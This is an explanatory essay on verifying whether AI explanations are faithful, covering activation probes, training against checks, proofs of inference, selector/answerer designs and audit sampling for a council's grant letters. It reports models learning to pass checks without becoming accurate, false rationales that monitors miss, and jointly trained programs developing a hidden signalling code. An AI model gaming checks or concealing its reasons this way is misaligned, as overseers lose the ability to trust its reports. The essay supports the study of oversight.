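Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models to write a rationale followed by a claim that software could check, such as how a program's running time grows. They added a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity over the words of the rationale and tried to predict the software's verdict. Training reduced the combined loss

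L = L_LM + λ_claim L_claim + λ_cons L_cons.

The three terms measure errors in predicting the next token, in the claim and in the classifier's prediction, and each λ sets the weight of its term.

When the models explained short programs, the classifier recovered the correct facts with an average score of 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the extra training. The explanations nevertheless described other programs, so a monitor that relied on this score would wrongly treat them as well grounded. For example, a model given a standard sorting program correctly claimed that its running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation described a program that adds up a list in a single pass. In a controlled rerun with GPT-2, explanations gave the right running time in only about 18% of the examples reviewed, which is worse than guessing among three options. Increasing λ_cons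 from 1 to 10,000 made no difference, because that term acts on the model's internal activity and does not push it to choose different words.

Ananthula and Kumarappan partly built in the mismatch by training the models on explanations that didn't match the programs, so the experiment gives no evidence of how often ordinary models write such explanations. It does show that a model's explanation can be false even when a classifier can read the relevant information inside the model almost perfectly.

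The result of such a reading also depends on which part of the text the investigator examines. In another setting, the researchers paired valid mathematical proofs with rationales that called them faulty, and faulty proofs with rationales that called them valid. A classifier trained on the model's activity over the rationale always matched the rationale's verdict, while one trained on the activity over the proof always matched the proof's actual validity.

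Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. In an artificial task, replacing the first-layer activity over the rationale changed the model's claim in 73–89% of cases after the extra training, and in 31% without it. The same replacement in the final layer had no effect, so an investigator who tried only that layer would have missed the influence. The models had a few layers and a known set of possible answers. For a large model and an ordinary refusal letter, nobody has a complete list of the internal causes to test.

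### When training targets the check

Once a developer rewards a model for passing a check, a pass becomes weaker evidence. The models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to win approval without becoming much more accurate. Rewarding models for passing any automatic check on rationales could create the same incentive.

Training against a check isn't always harmful, though. When Chandna and colleagues reran that experiment with a reward model that could read the whole story, accuracy rose. A check that measures the desired property directly is a good training target. Problems arise when the check is only a substitute for that property, as most checks on rationales are. For example, a model rewarded for exact quotations can satisfy the check by quoting trivial sentences.

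It can also be hard to notice that a check is too weak. *RAudit* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to handle criticism sensibly when GPT-4o was the judge, but often gave in to pressure according to a stronger judge, GPT-5.2. A developer who used only the weaker judge would have seen no problem to fix. Harsher auditing isn't a reliable remedy, because an authoritative tone made GPT-3.5 abandon correct answers 14.8% more often without making it more accurate.

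A developer can keep some checks secret and never train on them. This helps, but it helps less each time the developer uses those checks to choose which version of the model to release, because that choice also favours models that happen to pass.

### Proving which computation ran

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. A *proof of inference* shows that a particular model produced a particular output. The council's supplier first publishes a *commitment*, a code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. For each letter, it then supplies a proof that the committed model M, given the input x and a random seed r, wrote the output y:

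M(x, r) = y.

The seed fixes the random choices the model makes when it picks tokens. In a *zero-knowledge* version, anyone can check the proof without learning the parameters. Le Merrer and Trédan recommended exploring this approach because similar methods already let customers verify work done on remote computers, but in 2020 they knew of none adapted to explanations. Yadav and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs to audit a model while keeping it confidential.

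Such a proof would prevent a company from showing an auditor one model and using another on the public, a switch the auditor can't otherwise detect. But the rationale could still be false. For the sum of 36 and 59, a proof of inference would confirm that Claude wrote the explanation about carrying the 1, even though that explanation misdescribes the calculation. The proof also can't show that x contained every relevant paragraph.

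It would be more useful for the supplier to prove what the committed model decides on both the woman's real application and a copy with only the postcode changed, using the same seeds. If the decisions match, she knows that changing to that postcode would not have changed her result in those runs, without having to trust the supplier's account of the model. Sampling can't provide this guarantee about an individual decision. But the guarantee covers only one named influence, and the model might still infer where she lives from something else on the form. Generating a proof also takes far more computation than running the model, so doing this for every letter and every possible influence would take a great deal of computation.

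### Answering only from selected text

Another design makes the rationale part of the calculation. One program, the *selector*, reads the whole file and picks a few passages. A second program, the *answerer*, sees only those passages and decides the case. If f is the selector and g the answerer, then

s = f(x) and y = g(s).

The answerer can use only s, so the passages shown to the reader are the only text it used to make its decision. Unlike GopherCite, this system can't choose an answer first and then find a citation for it.

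The problem now arises in the selector. If it has access to the applicant's postcode, it might send only paragraph 4 for some postcodes, but paragraphs 4 and 6 for others. The answerer would correctly apply the text it receives, refusing the first group of carers and approving the second. The postcode would then determine the outcome, even though every letter accurately reported the text behind the answer.

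If the developer trains both programs together, the programs can also develop a private code. The selector might include paragraph 9, which says where to send the form, whenever the grant should be refused, and the answerer might learn to refuse whenever it sees paragraph 9. That paragraph would then cause the refusal without giving a reason for it. A yes-or-no decision needs only two signals, and a selector that picks three passages from 20 can send 1,140.

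A developer can reduce the risk by training the programs separately or having a person decide from the selected text. Removing the postcode from the selector's input guarantees that the selector can't use that field directly. None of these measures ensures that the selection is complete.

The programs must also actually be separate. Ananthula and Kumarappan describe a model that reads a Go position, writes an explanation and then makes a claim about who is winning. They block the model from reading the position directly when it makes the claim, so that information about the position has to pass through the explanation. But the model's internal activity at each word of the explanation has already drawn on the position and can carry information that the word doesn't express. Passing only the written text to a second model would keep that information from reaching the claim.

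### Where software can check every statement

Checking is easier when each statement in a rationale describes something measurable. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) presents a model that detects fake speech recordings and explains its decisions in fixed fields. The fields cover observations about the sound, the recording conditions, the location of any synthetic speech, and the type of system that generated it. Every type of statement can be checked without the model.

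The researchers released two versions that differ only in their training data. In tests, the version trained on less data stated the speech level correctly for at least 95% of recordings and the amount of background noise for 88–99%, but the range of frequencies present for only 64–91%. Because the fields are fixed, the model can't omit a category without leaving an obvious gap, so its descriptions are complete in a limited sense.

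The model's decision also depends on its stated reason. The researchers replaced the stated location of synthetic speech with its opposite, in wording the model hadn't seen in training, and had the model decide again. The decision followed the edited statement in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.8% without training on edited rationales. In this case, training on the check seems to have produced the dependence the researchers wanted, at least for the kinds of edit they tested.

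The extra training given to Ananthula and Kumarappan's models rewarded the right internal activity but did not target the wording of their rationales. VeriSpoof, by contrast, succeeded because it learned from rationales whose statements were true of each recording, and because it makes its decision after writing such statements.

Even so, software can measure speech level and noise on any recording, but contradicting the statements about them never changed the decision. The decision depends on the stated location of synthetic speech, which can be checked only against labels showing which parts are fake. Xiao and Dang had these labels for their test recordings, but a court examining an unknown voice message would not. The stated locations were also often imprecise. On two test sets with many short synthetic segments, their overlap with the true locations averaged only 0.25 and 0.31, where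 1 is a perfect match.

VeriSpoof's rationale explains only the decision that follows it. VeriSpoof can also answer immediately without a rationale, and on recordings with partly edited speech, the two methods agreed only 78.8% of the time. An organisation that acted on the immediate answer and then requested a rationale could get one that explains a different decision.

The council could copy parts of this design. Software can compare a stated length of residence with the application form and check that a cited paragraph exists. But the outcome also depends on whether the woman moved "to care for" her father, which software can't measure.

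### What 300 clean audits show

If no check can certify every letter, the council can audit a random sample. Suppose it issues a million letters, experts examine 300 of them thoroughly, and they find no faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The council can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate p is below about 1%, which still allows nearly 10,000 faulty letters in the million. The bound also assumes that the auditors notice every fault. If they catch only half, the probability that they find none in 300 letters is (1 − p/2)³⁰⁰, and the bound doubles to about 2%, or 20,000 letters.

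Assuming that auditors miss half of the faulty letters may not be too pessimistic, since Zhang and Wu's model judge accepted 16 of 42 deliberately corrupted rationales. The council could estimate the share of faulty letters its auditors catch by planting some among the real ones, though the estimate would apply only to the kinds of fault it planted.

The number of audits rises quickly as the council tries to rule out smaller numbers of faults. The table shows how many of a million letters it would have to audit, without finding a fault, to rule out each number with 95% confidence.

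| To rule out this many faults or more | If auditors catch every fault | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 29,500 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 259,000 | 518,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 | Not possible |

The last row is the closest sampling comes to a guarantee for every applicant. Even perfect auditors would have to read 95% of the letters. If they independently missed half the faults, reading all million letters would not be enough, because they would miss a single faulty letter half the time.

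A low overall error rate can also hide a group that the assistant treats badly every time. If carers covered by paragraph 6 make up 1% of applicants and the assistant wrongly refuses them all, a random sample of 300 letters will include about three of their letters on average, and about 5% of such samples will include none. Auditing 300 carers' letters separately would expose the fault, but only if the council thinks to check that group. The council must also draw a new sample after any substantial change to the model or the rules, because the old one came from a different system.

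### Impossible, or only unsolved

Some obstacles follow logically from what the checker can see, so better technology won't remove them unless the checker gains more access. Others are problems that nobody has solved.

| Task | Status | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out a hidden reason from one decision and one explanation | Proved impossible if the provider may lie and the user can't see the model | More queries, access to the model, or a narrow set of published rules |
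| Use queries to distinguish models that give the same output for every input | Impossible by definition | Access to the internals |
| Detect from replies alone that a company has shown the auditor a different model | Impossible if the substitute's replies are consistent | A trusted third party or a proof of inference |
| Show every exception that cites a rule by number | Possible for a complete, closed set of rules | Already feasible |
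| Decide whether any omitted passage matters | Unsolved in general | A reliable test of relevance and a complete collection of evidence |
| Give a complete account of a large model's reasons from its internals | Unsolved | Better methods for linking internal causes to words |
| Train a model so that it can't exploit the checks | Unsolved in general | Checks that measure the desired property itself |

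The theorem in *TRUST* doesn't contradict this, because it covers auditors' votes on reasoning they can see and assumes their error rates are known. The impossibility results have little bearing on an honest council that lets an independent inspector run its assistant and read its files. The inspector could test whether the woman's postcode mattered and find paragraph 6 in the rules. Doing the same for a million applicants would still require a reliable way to recognise the missing paragraph in each case.
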